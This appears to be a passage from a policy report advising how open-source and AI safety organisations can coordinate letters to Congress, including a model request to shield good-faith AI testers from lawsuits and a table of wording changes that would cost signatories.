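The same organisations signed together when somebody else did the work, so effort, low priority and small staffs explain their separate campaigns better than hostility does. If that is right, an organiser who brings them a finished draft will achieve more than a meeting to rebuild trust.

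### Joint letter, parallel letters or neither

Parallel letters are the sensible default. They put both camps on the record, let each give its real reasons, and require no negotiation beyond agreeing on the bill and perhaps the date. This approach suits public compute because the camps want it for different purposes and few people oppose it. The camps could still agree to request the same amount of money, so that an appropriations committee doesn't receive two different figures.

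A joint letter is worth the extra work when agreement between open-source and AI safety advocates is itself newsworthy, or when they need to agree on wording. Preemption met the first condition in 2025, with strong opponents and a lot of attention. A safe harbour for researchers meets the second, because separate letters could use the phrase for different protections, and legislators would have to guess which was meant.

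Whistleblower protection isn't ready for either kind of letter until an open-source advocate endorses the federal bill, even in two sentences.

Doing nothing is reasonable when a bill has no prospect of advancing or when its text is about to change. It is a poor choice if the only reason is that the organisation can't afford a campaign. A short endorsement takes an hour or two, and it would have counted the same as a long letter in Lorenz's data.

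### Running a joint letter

A joint campaign is better limited to one request, because each addition gives somebody a reason to refuse. The passage on binding safeguards may have had this effect in the letter on the Hugging Face break-in.

**A joint statement should leave out contested claims about risk.** The signers need to agree on what Congress should do, but not on why. They can safely include the number of researchers who lost their accounts, if it is right, but a sentence on the probability of catastrophe will take up the whole negotiation. Each camp can give its own reasons in a separate covering note, which also answers Dodyk's worry that a coalition will hide what its members know.

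**A joint campaign should have an organiser that both camps trust.** Public Knowledge is an obvious candidate because it signed all eight shared letters and belongs to neither camp. The Center for Democracy and Technology is another, since it has drafted a submission with Mozilla and signed a whistleblower letter with Encode. One person from each camp should still write the first draft with the organiser, so that the camps don't just sign another letter that somebody else wrote.

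**Partners should agree on how to approve changes.** Convergence's *Winning coalitions* describes the usual options, from unanimous consent to a delegate who consults every partner and then decides. Unanimity works for three drafters but not for forty signatories. A practical arrangement is for the drafters to agree on every word, take comments from a few likely signatories for a week, and then freeze the text, which everyone else can sign or decline.

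If a small non-profit's director or board has to approve the final text, two weeks is a sensible minimum. An upcoming vote may leave only two days, so it helps to have a paragraph approved beforehand. Demand Progress reused much of its text from one preemption letter to the next, which presumably made the later letters quicker to approve.

The joint letter should say what each signatory may still oppose, and one sentence is enough. It should also give the version and date of the bill it supports, because late amendments like those to SB 53 can leave a group listed as supporting a text it no longer backs. The organiser and signatories can agree in advance which amendments would end the joint endorsement and who will tell the sponsor.

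Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues argue that a long list of endorsers helps partly because more organisations are then lobbying members directly. A signatory that makes no calls adds little to this lobbying, so after sending the letter, the organiser could ask each one to contact two offices.

### A model request

This request covers the narrowest protection for outside researchers, a ban on lawsuits:

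> We ask Congress to bar AI developers from suing anyone who tests an AI model in good faith, takes care to avoid harm, protects other people's data, and gives the developer reasonable time to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. We make no joint request about the release of AI models. Each signatory remains free to support or oppose any other measure.

Small changes would probably lose some of the signatories. These predictions are inferences from positions the organisations and their staff have taken elsewhere.

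| Change | Likely to leave | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add "to reduce the risk of human extinction" | Mozilla, Hugging Face | Both signed a letter asking for protections tied to demonstrated harms |
| Add "because open models are safer" | Most AI safety advocates | The claim takes a side in the main dispute |
| Replace "anyone who" with "an approved researcher who" | EleutherAI | It grew out of a volunteer group, and a staff member co-wrote a proposal to protect anybody who follows the rules |
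| Delete the time to fix a flaw | Safety groups that work on biological risks | Early publication could help an attacker |
| Add "and to require developers to pass such tests before release" | Mozilla, Hugging Face | A test that can block a release works like a licence |
| Add "or suspending the account of" after "suing" | AI companies, and perhaps some safety groups | A company might have to keep answering a stranger's questions about pathogens |
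| Add "in place of state laws on AI testing" | Mozilla, Encode | Both signed four letters against preemption in 2025 |

The phrase about suspended accounts is the hardest to give up, because researchers have lost accounts more often than they have faced lawsuits. Leaving it out makes the letter easier to sign but less useful. Once the drafters know who signed the first letter, they could include the phrase in a second, with conditions for research on dangerous subjects.

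The organiser should show the draft letter early to the organisations most likely to refuse to sign, perhaps Hugging Face and the Future of Life Institute. If one of them supports the request but doesn't want to sign with the other camp, the two camps can send separate letters with the same first sentence, so that Congress still receives one definition of good-faith testing.
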